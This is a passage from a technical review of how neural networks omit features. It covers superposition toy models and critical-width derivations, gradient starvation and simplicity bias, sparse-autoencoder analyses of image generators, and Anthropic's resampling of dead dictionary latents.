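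At 601 examples, the six-sided solution's lower loss adds 601 × 0.02055 = 12.35 in its favor. Its higher coefficient adds 1.5 × ln 601 = 9.60 against it and its larger weights add 2.75, which also totals 12.35. The formula therefore predicts that the five-sided solution has the larger share below 601 examples and the six-sided one above. The version with an averaged feature would overtake the one with a silent feature only at about 1,600 examples, by which point the six-sided solution has a much larger share than either.

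Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by sampling from the posterior with a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their probability. They repeated this for ten datasets at each sample size, and the shift from five features to six happened between 600 and 700 examples. Their method of classifying the samples became unreliable below 400 examples, so they advise against treating agreement with the theory in that range as strong evidence.

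Even this random walk can get trapped. At 4,000 examples, most of the walks started near the five-sided solution with an averaged feature, and only one of those reached the six-sided solution.

The same data can therefore favour six features while gradient descent stays at five. Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that each transition during training has a counterpart in the posterior as the amount of data grows, but a transition in the posterior need not have one in training. In the training transitions they saw, loss fell and estimated complexity rose, which fits the hypothesis. Their analysis was inconclusive for two of these transitions, between squares with very few working corners. Their estimates of the coefficient for such solutions were also rough and sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true value.

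### More active features and more dimensions

All of these exact results rely on two hidden dimensions and one active feature per input. Neubauer and Assis relaxed the second condition. Each of their inputs had at least one active feature, and each of the other features was active with a probability that they varied over 4,000 runs. Six-sided solutions remained best up to a probability of 3.6%. At 6.2% the best solution was a pentagon, at about 19% it was four-sided, and at about 33% the good solutions had three or four sides. Some runs that started with six sides lost a feature during the run. At 19%, one of these ended as a square with another vector close to zero.

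A theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues helps to explain why denser inputs favour fewer corners. It gives an exact test, in any number of dimensions, for whether the toy model can always identify which features are active when up to k of them are on. The features are either 0 or 1, and only the pattern of zero and non-zero outputs has to be right. By this test, three vectors at 120 degrees let the model identify any two active features. With a square, pentagon or hexagon, only one active feature is guaranteed to be identified correctly. In a square, for instance, two opposite features cancel out if both are on.

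With more dimensions, a network can handle many more active features at once. In one arrangement of 50 features in 25 dimensions, every pair of vectors has an overlap of 1/7, ignoring signs. This arrangement can always identify up to three active features, according to Ivanitskiy and colleagues' formula. Typical inputs are easier than the worst case, and the paper shows an example in which six active features are identified correctly. For random inputs and well-spread vectors, the number of active features a network can handle grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions d, while the worst-case guarantee grows only with the square root of d.

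*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of similar networks. The bounds are tight when the inputs are very sparse.

None of these theorems shows that gradient descent will find such good weights. Guo and colleagues studied which features networks learn in training when there are many more features and dimensions.

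## Ten thousand features in a narrow network

Guo and colleagues trained the toy model on 10,000 features, using hidden layers of different widths m. The features are equally important and equally frequent. On average, Ē features are active on each input, so each feature is active with probability p = Ē/10,000. An active feature's strength is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 2. In the main example, Ē is 50, so p is 0.005.

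Wide networks treat all the features alike, but narrow networks treat some differently from others, even though nothing in the data distinguishes them.

### Two groups of identical features

In the narrow networks, the representation vectors split into two groups, one with lengths of around 1 and the other with lengths near zero. The biases split in the same way. The first group was larger in wider networks, and it contained every feature once the width reached what Guo and colleagues call the critical width. With 50 active features on average, the networks represented all 10,000 features from a width of about 350, or about 29 features per dimension.

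To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use the formula

r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴

where sᵢ is the length of feature i's vector. If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. They found that r was larger than m at every width, so even the networks that left features out were using superposition.

The opposed pair from the two-feature model explains why. A network that gives each of m features its own dimension can add another feature by pointing its vector directly opposite that of an existing feature. With p = 0.005, this removes about 0.0066 of loss and adds only about 0.00003, so for rare, independent features some superposition is always better than none.

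In the two-feature model, the best weight jumped from 0 to −1 at the crossover. Here each vector is still either long or nearly zero, but the share of features with long vectors rises smoothly to 100% as the width grows. Guo and colleagues therefore describe the change as a continuous phase transition.

Measuring the lengths directly matters because Bal's other measure, a score for how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, can be low even when a feature is represented. In a network with 160 features and 20 dimensions, every feature scored about 0.08, below the cutoff of 0.1 for a feature that might be missing. But the vectors had an average squared length of 1.40, so the network had represented all the features. Their scores were low because each one overlapped slightly with many others.

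### The cost of leaving a feature out

As before, the best constant output for an omitted feature is its mean, here p or 0.005, and the cost is its variance, which does not depend on the width. An active feature's strength has a mean square of 4/3, so this cost is

4p/3 − p² = 0.00667 − 0.00003 = 0.00664

The trained networks usually didn't learn this constant. The biases of omitted features typically settled at negative values, so their output was zero. In the terms used for the six-feature model, these features were silent rather than averaged. Outputting zero instead of the constant raises the loss by only p², or about 0.4%, but it leaves these features with no gradient to restore them.

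### The cost of representing a feature

Every active feature that the network represents interferes with the other features it represents. If many vectors spread out evenly in m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m. Each active feature then adds about 4/(3m) to the variance of the interference. If the network represents all 10,000 features and 50 are active, the variance is about 67/m.

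The standard deviation of the interference is about 0.26 at a width of 1,000. It rises to about 0.82 at a width of 100, which is close to the average strength of an active feature. Omitted features do not add to the interference because their vectors are close to zero.

A negative bias can remove most of the interference. For every active feature there are about 200 inactive ones whose output should be zero, so the bias must block all but the rarest large readings. If interference follows a normal distribution, the best bias is roughly √(2 ln(n/Ē)) standard deviations below zero. With n = 10,000 features, of which Ē = 50 are active, this is about 3.3 standard deviations. The formula holds only in the limit where active features are very rare.

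As in the smaller models, the bias and the longer vectors that make up for it distort the readings of active features. In the same limit, this distortion accounts for most of the remaining error. Guo and colleagues derive the loss for each represented feature, which for these strengths is

L_rep ≈ (2/3) · (Ē²r / n²m) · log(n/Ē)

So the loss falls as the network gets wider and rises as the network represents more features.

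### Deriving the critical width

The network can choose how many features to represent. Let f = r/n be the share that it represents, and let U = 4p/3 be the cost of omitting one feature, ignoring the tiny p² term. To shorten the formula, write M for Ē log(n/Ē). The cost of each represented feature is then U·fM/(2m), and the average loss over all features is

L = U · [f²M/(2m) + (1 − f)]

The slope with respect to f is U(fM/m − 1), which is zero at f = m/M. Below a width of M, the best share is therefore less than 1. Above it, representing everything is best. The critical width is

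m* = Ē log(n/Ē)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is 50 × log 200, or about 265. (The factor in front of Ē is exactly 1 when strengths are spread evenly from zero upwards.) The table gives the loss as a fraction of the loss from omitting every feature.

| Width | Features represented in the best case | Loss in the best case | Loss if all are represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | about 5,700 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
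| 200 | about 7,550 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 265 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

At a width of 200, omitting about a quarter of the features lowers the total loss by 6%, even though each feature in a network that represents all of them adds about two thirds as much loss as an omitted one. The total falls because every represented feature interferes with all the others, so omitting some reduces the loss on the rest. Representing and omitting a feature add the same loss at a width of about 132, but the critical width is twice that because of this effect on other features.

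### How far to trust the formula

The formula gives 265, but the trained networks represented every feature only at about 350 and above. The formula assumes that log(n/Ē) is much larger than 1, but here that value is only 5.3. Guo and colleagues say that experiments can't reach the range where the formula would be accurate.

It also gets some details wrong. Below the critical width, it predicts a constant 38 features per dimension, but in the trained networks this ratio peaked near the transition. It also predicts that a wider spread of feature strengths raises the critical width, but in the experiments it lowered it. Guo and colleagues get much closer to the experiments when they minimise their approximate loss numerically instead of taking the limit. So I would trust the formula for how the critical width grows with the number of active features, but much less for the exact width.

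A theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues independently supports this growth rate. It shows that, for random inputs, a toy model of width m can identify on the order of m/log n active features. Identifying Ē active features therefore requires a width of order Ē log n, which is nearly the same rule.

Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from omitted features, and the loss is proportional to Ē. Well above it, most of the loss comes from interference, and the loss grows roughly with Ē² and falls as 1/m.

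In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) had already derived similar scaling for large networks by assuming that a network treats all features alike. They also built weights by hand from a regular grid of 1s and −1s, tuned the two remaining numbers, and matched the loss of trained networks.

The two papers disagree about narrow networks, though. Cowsik and colleagues reported that differences between features faded as their networks grew, at every sparsity and relative width they tested. Some of the disagreement may arise because their model uses separate matrices for encoding and decoding, while Guo and colleagues use one matrix for both.

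### When some features are rarer than others

Real features are not equally common, so Guo and colleagues also made the probability of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i^ε. A larger ε means a steeper drop from common features to rare ones. With ε = 0.2, the most common feature is about five times as frequent as the average.

The networks tended to represent common features first and rare ones last. This fits the loss calculation, because omitting a feature adds about 4/3 times its probability to the loss, so omitting rare features adds the least. A larger ε raised the critical width but lowered the loss. Common features took up a larger share of the hidden space and received less interference, so their biases were less negative and their vectors slightly shorter.

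Features no longer divide clearly into two groups when their frequencies are very unequal. At ε = 2, vector lengths changed gradually from common to rare features, with no gap between represented and omitted ones. Guo and colleagues found a clear transition only up to an ε of about 1. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports an exponent near 1 for token frequencies in several text collections, which puts language close to that limit. Even if the theory applies to language models, the boundary between represented and omitted features might be blurred.

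Correlations between features also affect the critical width, which rose when the number of active features varied more from input to input. Guo and colleagues tested only moderate variation, and they expect different behaviour at the extreme. If all features were always active together, for example, a single vector could encode whether they were on.

### Stuck, or already at the best solution?

In the six-feature model, training often stopped at five features although six would have been better. Did the narrow networks here get stuck in the same way?

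The networks probably didn't leave features out because training got stuck in a poor local optimum. In Guo and colleagues' theory, the number of represented features is the one that minimises the loss, and the trained networks represented close to that number across a range of widths. When they repeated several settings with ten random seeds, the differences in loss and in the share of represented features were too small to see on their plots. Training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 changed nothing.

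Every vector began with a length of 1 and a random direction, so training had to shrink thousands of them to almost nothing. This is further evidence that these features didn't simply fail to grow. In the two-feature trap, by contrast, the omitted feature's weight started near zero and stayed there.

A theorem about a similar model supports the same conclusion. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced ReLU with an odd power, such as cubing, and removed the bias. With cubing, they prove that no choice of weights can reduce the loss by more than a constant times p·m³ compared with always outputting zero. The loss from outputting zero is proportional to p·n, so if n is far larger than m³, most of it remains however well the network is trained. To show what is achievable, they construct weights that encode at most m³ features and give all the others zero vectors.

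These results don't rule out the possibility that a quite different arrangement might do better in narrow networks. Guo and colleagues' theory compares only arrangements in which all represented features have equally long vectors, and it assumes that interference is normally distributed. Above the critical width, the trained networks did slightly better than the theory predicts, because training made large positive interference rarer than in a normal distribution.

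All the runs also started with long vectors and zero biases. If training silenced too many features early on, those features would have had no gradient to recover, and this could have happened in all ten seeds. Fewer starting points can lead to the best solution than to a worse one, as McGrath found for the two-feature model of Elhage and colleagues. Runs that start from very short vectors, or from a network that already omits most features, would help check this.

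Even if a network omits the optimal number of features, which ones it omits is arbitrary. The features are interchangeable, so swapping an omitted feature with a represented one gives a different network with the same loss. The network's width and the data determine how many features are missing, and the random initialization and training batches presumably determine which ones.

### Omission caused by training

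*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* provides a contrasting case, in which a better solution was clearly available. Its largest toy models had 10,240 features, with one active on average, and widths from 8 to 1,024. Some runs used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, and these networks represented only about as many features as they had dimensions. Other runs replaced the decay with a term that pulled each vector's length towards 1. These networks represented every feature and reached a lower loss at the same width on the same kind of data.

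Capacity can't explain the omissions in the first set of runs, since networks of the same size did better. These omissions also need not be local minima of the reconstruction loss, because weight decay separately pulls weights towards zero. In smaller models, very strong decay left some networks with fewer represented features than dimensions, although each of those features could have had its own dimension. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, so it can't account for their results.

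This suggests a way to tell the two kinds of omission apart. If changing the training procedure, with width and data held fixed, recovers the missing features and lowers the loss, then training caused the omission. If only a wider network recovers them, limited capacity is the more likely cause, although an untried training procedure might still work.

For language models, the evidence so far covers only a small part of the network. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* examined the output layers of four families of models, treating each token as a feature. These layers have far more tokens than dimensions, but no token's vector had shrunk to zero. Shi and colleagues caution that such measurements do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Tokens are also much simpler than most concepts, so a model could represent every token and still lack some concepts. Narrow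 copies of larger networks show signs of a capacity limit. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) finds a floor on their loss when they are narrower than a critical width.

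## Networks trained on a task that drop usable features

The toy models described so far only have to reproduce their input. Most networks have to compute something from their input, such as a class label or the next word, which creates new ways to lose a feature. A network might carry a feature through its layers without computing anything from it, or ignore the feature because another one already gives the right answer.

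### More functions than neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a network with 50 neurons that has to compute 100 functions. The input is a list of 100 features, each usually zero and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. The target for each feature is

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The network writes the features into a 1,000-dimensional space called the residual stream, where each feature has a fixed random unit vector. The neurons read from the stream, apply ReLU and add their results back to it. The network then reads each output along the vector of the matching input feature. Since the stream already carries xᵢ to the output, the neurons only have to supply ReLU(xᵢ).

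One simple solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. Each ignored feature adds 1/6 to the loss on average when it is active, because ReLU(xᵢ) is zero half the time and has a mean square of 1/3 otherwise. Averaged over all 100 features, the loss per active feature is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss than this and responded about equally to every feature, so it seemed to be sharing neurons between features.

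Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite at right angles. Their dot products are typically about 0.03, so each output picks up around 3% of every other active feature. The neurons can partly cancel this leakage, which means that their real target is

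ReLU(x) + Mx

Here the mixing matrix M contains the leakage with its sign reversed. It acts as label noise, since nobody intended the network to learn it.

Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the network in a simpler form that let them choose the mixing matrix M. With M set to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. Increasing the size of M's entries lowered the loss until the entries reached about 0.03. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, its loss immediately returned to 0.0833.

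The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions that M strengthens most. The loss is probably lower because mixing makes some combinations of features affect it more than others, so 50 neurons can cover those combinations and leave out the rest. Bhagat and colleagues also constructed weights from M alone. These achieved a loss below 0.0833 but did not match the trained network, so part of its solution remains unexplained.

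### Ignoring half the features can be optimal

When there is no mixing and each input has one active feature, we can show that the solution that ignores 50 features is not a suboptimal local minimum.

The network has no biases, so when only one feature is active and its value is positive, the outputs are proportional to that value. We can therefore write all the network's responses as a 100 × 100 matrix, which should ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because the responses pass through 50 neurons, the matrix has a rank of at most 50. The closest matrix of that rank differs from the ideal by a total squared error of 50, the same error as ignoring 50 features.

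Many other solutions have the same error as this one. Suppose two features share a neuron, with input and output weights of 1/√2. When only one feature is on, at strength 1, both outputs are 1/2. The squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for each feature, or 1 for the two together. Reconstructing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other also gives a total of 1.

Using the fourth power of the error breaks the tie, because sharing then gives a total loss of 1/4, while ignoring a feature still gives a loss of 1. When trained on this loss without mixing, the network learns all 100 features about equally well. The change works by penalizing a few large errors more than many small ones, not by helping the network escape a local optimum.

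### An offset built from other features

Bhagat and colleagues found that when features are active on more than about 20% of inputs, the trained network learns a different solution, in which about half the features get one neuron each and the network barely responds to the rest. The network still outperforms the obvious solution on these dense inputs.

Adding a constant equal to the average of ReLU(xᵢ) would reduce the error on the ignored outputs, but the architecture has no biases to supply it. The sum of the 50 working neurons' outputs can substitute for it, because those outputs are never negative and their sum is fairly steady when many are active at once. The network can add a small multiple w of this sum to every ignored output.

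The best multiple follows from the averages. If each feature is active with probability p, ReLU(xᵢ) has mean μ = p/4 and variance v = p/6 − p²/16. Minimising the expected squared error gives

w = μ² / (v + 50μ²)

A true bias would lower the error on an ignored feature by μ². The substitute achieves a fraction 50μ²/(v + 50μ²) of that.

| Probability of being active | Best weight w | Error removed by the substitute | Error removed by a true bias |
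|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 36% | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.06% | 0.4% |

For rare features, the sum is usually zero with occasional spikes, so it makes a poor constant.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this explanation by setting the weights by hand. The hand-set network computed 50 features exactly and used one small positive weight for every connection to the other outputs. On dense inputs without mixing, it matched or beat the trained networks. They did not test it with mixing.

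An ignored output in this network still varies with the input, because the borrowed offset changes with the other features. A varying output therefore doesn't prove that the network responds to the matching feature. In the original architecture, the residual stream still carries the ignored feature's value, so a probe could read it there even though the network doesn't compute the function of that feature.

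### Narrow students of a language model

The evidence of omission is less direct for language models. Sarkar and Deka's *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* studies omission in distillation, which trains a smaller network (the student) to match the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Small students tend to stop improving while their loss is still well above zero. The paper attributes this to features that do not fit into the student's narrower layers.

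The teacher was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Sarkar and Deka trained a sparse autoencoder on its twelfth layer and treated the 28,665 live latents as features. About 218 were active on each token. Their capacity formula, which amounts to the critical-width rule of Guo and colleagues, allows about 27 features per dimension, so representing all 28,665 would take a width of about 1,065. They assumed that a student keeps the most important features and predicted its floor from the importance of the rest.

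Five students were then trained with the same depth as the teacher. The floor measures how far a student's probabilities are from the teacher's, where zero is a perfect match.

| Student width | Parameters | Features that should fit | Measured floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 |
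| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 |

Wider students have lower floors, as the theory predicts, but limited capacity can't explain the floor of 0.586 in the last row. That student has the teacher's width and depth, so it could in principle copy the teacher's weights and reach zero. Its floor must therefore come from training. Sarkar and Deka treat this amount as a fixed baseline for every student and attribute the rest of each floor to omitted features. At width 128, they attribute 56% of the floor to omitted features. But training may not leave the same gap in a narrow student as in a wide one. Training the narrowest student for a third longer also lowered its floor by 2.8%, so it hadn't fully converged.

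The theory fits the floors closely, with an R² of 0.993, but it has two free parameters for five data points. The paper also reports a simple power law with three free parameters and an R² of 0.998. The power law gives a floor of 0.13 for very wide students, which conflicts with a fixed baseline of 0.586.

The toy-model tests of the formula are also hard to judge. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual floors but were systematically too high. The paper reports "MAPE = 93.9%" as a sign of accuracy, but MAPE normally stands for mean absolute percentage error, and 93.9% would be a very large error.

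Interference between features could produce a similar pattern even if networks dropped none of them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* found that the part of the loss that depends on model size falls roughly as 1/width in four families of language models, including Pythia. This is expected if models represent all their features with overlap. The floors of the four widest students also lie almost on a straight line when plotted against 1/width.

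That line would put the narrowest student at about 1.56, well above its measured 1.32. Loss depends less on width once a network starts to omit features, so this bend could be a sign of omission. But omission would then begin at a width of roughly 256 or less, far below the predicted 1,065.

Sarkar and Deka also trained linear probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text was in French or about sport. In the narrowest student, probe accuracy differed from the teacher's by 1.3 percentage points on average. The French probe was 98.9% accurate in that student and 99.4% accurate in the teacher. They conclude that the floor comes from losing thousands of much narrower features, each with a tiny effect. That is possible, but they did not identify any feature that the teacher represents and a student lacks. They suggest probing for individual latents next, which would be a much better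 test.

### When one feature removes the signal for another

A network can also fail to learn features when it has ample capacity. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks (2018)* introduced the term gradient starvation for one cause, in which frequent features reduce the gradient for rarer ones, so the network learns the rarer ones more slowly.

The effect comes from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a network that gives an example the score s has the loss

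log(1 + e^(−ys))

The gradient with respect to the score has size 1/(1 + e^(ys)), which is 0.5 at a score of zero. If one feature alone has raised ys to 5, the size is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, so a second feature in the same example has very little gradient to learn from. The toy model does not have this problem because each of its features has its own output and error.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. In one version, a straight line could barely separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal coordinate. Shifting the points slightly made a straight-line separation impossible, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the first version, longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to produce the curved boundary.

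"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the network's response to j at the end of training. For a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights, the paper derives conditions under which the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker one. With weight decay, this network's loss has only one minimum, so the weak response to the second feature is part of the best solution, and a better starting point would not help.

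*Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay in the loss with a penalty on the squared scores. Smaller scores keep the gradient from vanishing, so the network can still learn other features. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary even when a straight line would have been enough.

Networks also tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer, a related tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) trained classifiers on data with several predictive features. In one dataset, a single straight cut could separate the classes using the simplest feature, while the other features required several cuts. The study then randomised features one group at a time and measured AUC, a score that is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Randomising all the complex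 features left the AUC at 1.0, but randomising the simple one reduced it to 0.5. The result held for three types of network and when more complex features were added.

These experiments used artificial or partly artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

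### Learned features that are hard to see

Randomising a feature shows whether the output depends on it, but the hidden layers may encode the feature even when the output doesn't depend on it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024)*, a probe could decode a simple input feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with random weights.

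The paper's main experiments concern features that the network does use. A four-layer network learned to compute two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network computed both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

Lampinen and colleagues plotted the network's activations along the two directions of greatest variation. The points formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one. The hard feature showed up only in directions with less variation. Someone who looked only at the plot might conclude that the network had never learned it.

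Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features present in 10% of the data also accounted for less variation than equally difficult features present in half of it. The size of these biases depended on the architecture and optimiser, and in some cases the direction reversed.

Sparse autoencoders have difficulty with features that account for little of the variation in a network's activations, because they are trained mainly to reduce squared reconstruction error. A latent for such a feature reduces that error only slightly, even if the network's answer depends completely on the feature.

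### Concepts that image generators rarely draw

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for missing concepts in images from four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images that the generators had trained on, and used each generator to generate a new image from every caption.

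To compare the real and generated images, they passed both through DINOv2, a separate vision network, and then through a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents trained on DINOv2's activations. For each latent, they subtracted its average activation on real images from its average on generated ones and converted the difference to a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no difference. They called a concept suppressed if its score was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9.

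The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Palm trees and wooden backgrounds appeared too often. Some gaps were specific to one generator. Kandinsky, for example, left out a pan that the other three drew. Scores for the two versions of Stable Diffusion correlated at 0.82, while Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

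Rare concepts tended to have larger discrepancies, especially among the suppressed ones. This resembles the toy models, which omit rare features first, but the cause could be different. Bohacek and colleagues measured only the finished images, so they did not test whether each generator's hidden layers represented the missing concepts.

A generator might represent DVD discs and still seldom draw them. It turns a caption into an image in many steps, and a later step could lose a concept that an earlier one represents. The generator might also favour more typical images, or the caption might not mention the object. Bohacek and colleagues attribute some of the largest mismatches to vague or inaccurate captions. DINOv2 or its dictionary might also fail to recognise an unusual drawing of a disc. Because the scores compare averages, a low score could mean that a concept never appears or that it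 appears only occasionally or faintly.

Researchers could help separate these possibilities by asking each generator directly for a DVD disc, many times and in different words. A generator that sometimes draws one can represent the concept. If it never does, researchers could probe its hidden layers on captions with and without the disc to find out whether the information is there and where it disappears.

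## Anthropic's first dictionary and the resampling of dead latents

Gradient descent also trains the dictionaries that researchers use to look for missing concepts, and it can leave many of the dictionaries' latents permanently inactive, or dead. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic encountered this problem in 2023 and introduced resampling, which gives dead latents new weights during training.

Anthropic's researchers studied a transformer with a single layer, which took little compute to train and analyse. They collected 10 billion vectors of activations from its 512 neurons, using 40 million passages of text. They trained each dictionary on these activations for a million steps, with 8,192 vectors per step. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons.

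Many of these latents had clear meanings. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. Others responded to DNA sequences or to base64, a way of writing data as text. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

### How a latent dies

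The dictionary's loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a constant λ times the sum of all latent activations. Take a single latent with activation z and a decoder direction of length 1. For a given input, let c be the amount in that direction that the other latents have not yet reconstructed. The part of the loss that depends on z is

(c − z)² + λz

This is lowest at z = c − λ/2, or at z = 0 if c is below λ/2. With λ = 0.5, the best activation is 0 for a latent that could supply a missing 0.2, and 0.75 for one that could supply a missing 1.

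Decoder directions are random at the start of training, and a random direction in 512 dimensions typically captures only about 4% of an input's length. On the inputs that activate a new latent, c is therefore often below λ/2 or negative. Gradient descent then lowers the latent's activation by changing its encoder weights and bias. The latent survives if its decoder comes to point in a useful direction before the latent stops activating.

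A change to the bias affects the latent on every input. Suppose the encoder weights contribute at most 0.4 on any input and the bias is −0.3, so the activation never exceeds 0.1. If one large update lowers the bias by 0.15, their sum can't exceed −0.05, and ReLU outputs zero on every input.

The latent is now stuck, like a silent feature in the six-feature toy model. ReLU blocks the gradient to its encoder weights and bias, and its decoder direction gets no gradient because it is multiplied by the latent's activation, which is zero.

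The exception is the bias b_pre, which the dictionary subtracts from every activation vector, so a change in b_pre also changes the dead latent's input. When Simon and colleagues froze this bias in an experiment on artificial activations, latents with permanently negative inputs never recovered.

Some latents are dead before training even begins. If the activations share a large constant offset, a latent whose encoder points away from that offset can start with a negative input on everything. For 100,000 test inputs, Simon and colleagues estimate the share of such latents as

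Φ(−4.26/γ)

Here γ is the size of the average activation vector divided by the size of the variation around it, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula gives about 0.001% at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15.

Bricken and colleagues started b_pre at the geometric median of the activations, a kind of average that resists outliers. This removes most of the offset, so their latents presumably died mainly during training. They found that the number of deaths seemed to depend on the optimizer and to increase with higher learning rates, smaller batches, more repetitive data and longer training.

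### The resampling procedure

Resampling takes place after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps. Each round has six steps:

1. Find every latent that has not activated in the previous 12,500 training steps, which cover about 102 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the dictionary's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
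4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities, rescale it to length 1, and use it as the latent's new decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights in the same direction, with 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder weights. Set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear the optimizer's records for every weight and bias that changed.

Adam, the optimizer used here, is a version of gradient descent that sets the size of each step using running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares. After a reset, these averages still come from the old weights, so the first steps could be the wrong size.

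With Adam's usual settings, nearly all of this record would already have decayed after 12,500 steps without the latent firing. Clearing it matters more if the procedure declares a latent dead sooner. After 100 steps without firing, for instance, about 90% of the average squared gradient would remain.

The last round of resampling comes only a tenth of the way through training, so a latent that dies during the remaining 900,000 steps is not resampled.

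### One reset in numbers

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, b_pre is zero, and the random set contains three inputs, with losses of 1, 2 and 5. The squared losses are 1, 4 and 25, so the probability of picking the third input is 25/30, or 83%. If the probabilities were proportional to the losses themselves, it would be 63%.

Suppose the procedure draws the third input, (3, 4), which the dictionary reconstructs as (2, 2). The error is (1, 2), and its squared length is 5, which we use as the loss, leaving out the sparsity penalty for simplicity. The input has length 5, so the new decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder weights of live latents have an average length of 1.5, the new encoder weights have length 0.3, which makes them (0.18, 0.24).

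On the same input, the latent's activation is now 0.18 × 3 + 0.24 × 4 = 1.5. It adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) to the reconstruction, which becomes (2.9, 3.2). The loss falls from 5 to 0.65.

If the encoder weights had their full length, the activation would be 7.5 and the reconstruction would overshoot to (6.5, 8), raising the loss to 28.25.

The small weights also limit how much the new latent worsens the reconstruction of other inputs. Suppose the dictionary reconstructed (4, −1) perfectly before the resampling. The new latent activates on it at 0.48 and adds an error of 0.23. With full-length weights, it would activate at 2.4 and add an error of 5.76.

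Even so, the resets caused sudden spikes in the loss, and Bricken and colleagues found that training diverged if they resampled too often.

### Dead and extremely rare latents

Of the dictionary's 4,096 latents, 168 did not activate on any of 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, about 11% of the dictionary, from their later analysis.

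Anthropic reports that resampling dead latents lowered the total loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable. It worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. However, Anthropic did not publish rigorous tests of its individual training choices, so it is hard to say how much resampling helped.

In many of their dictionaries, the latents fell into two groups by how often they activated. In one dictionary, the groups centred on roughly one activation per 100,000 tokens and one per 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, and almost none in the rarer group were.

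Resampling tends to miss these extremely rare latents. A latent that activates once per 10 million tokens would activate about ten times during the 12,500-step window, so it would not count as dead. Longer training killed more of these latents, which suggests that many were already close to dying.

The problem grew with dictionary width, and in very wide dictionaries most latents ended up in the rare group. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work, found that the encoder weights of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, even in dictionaries trained from different random starts. The latents' decoder directions looked random.

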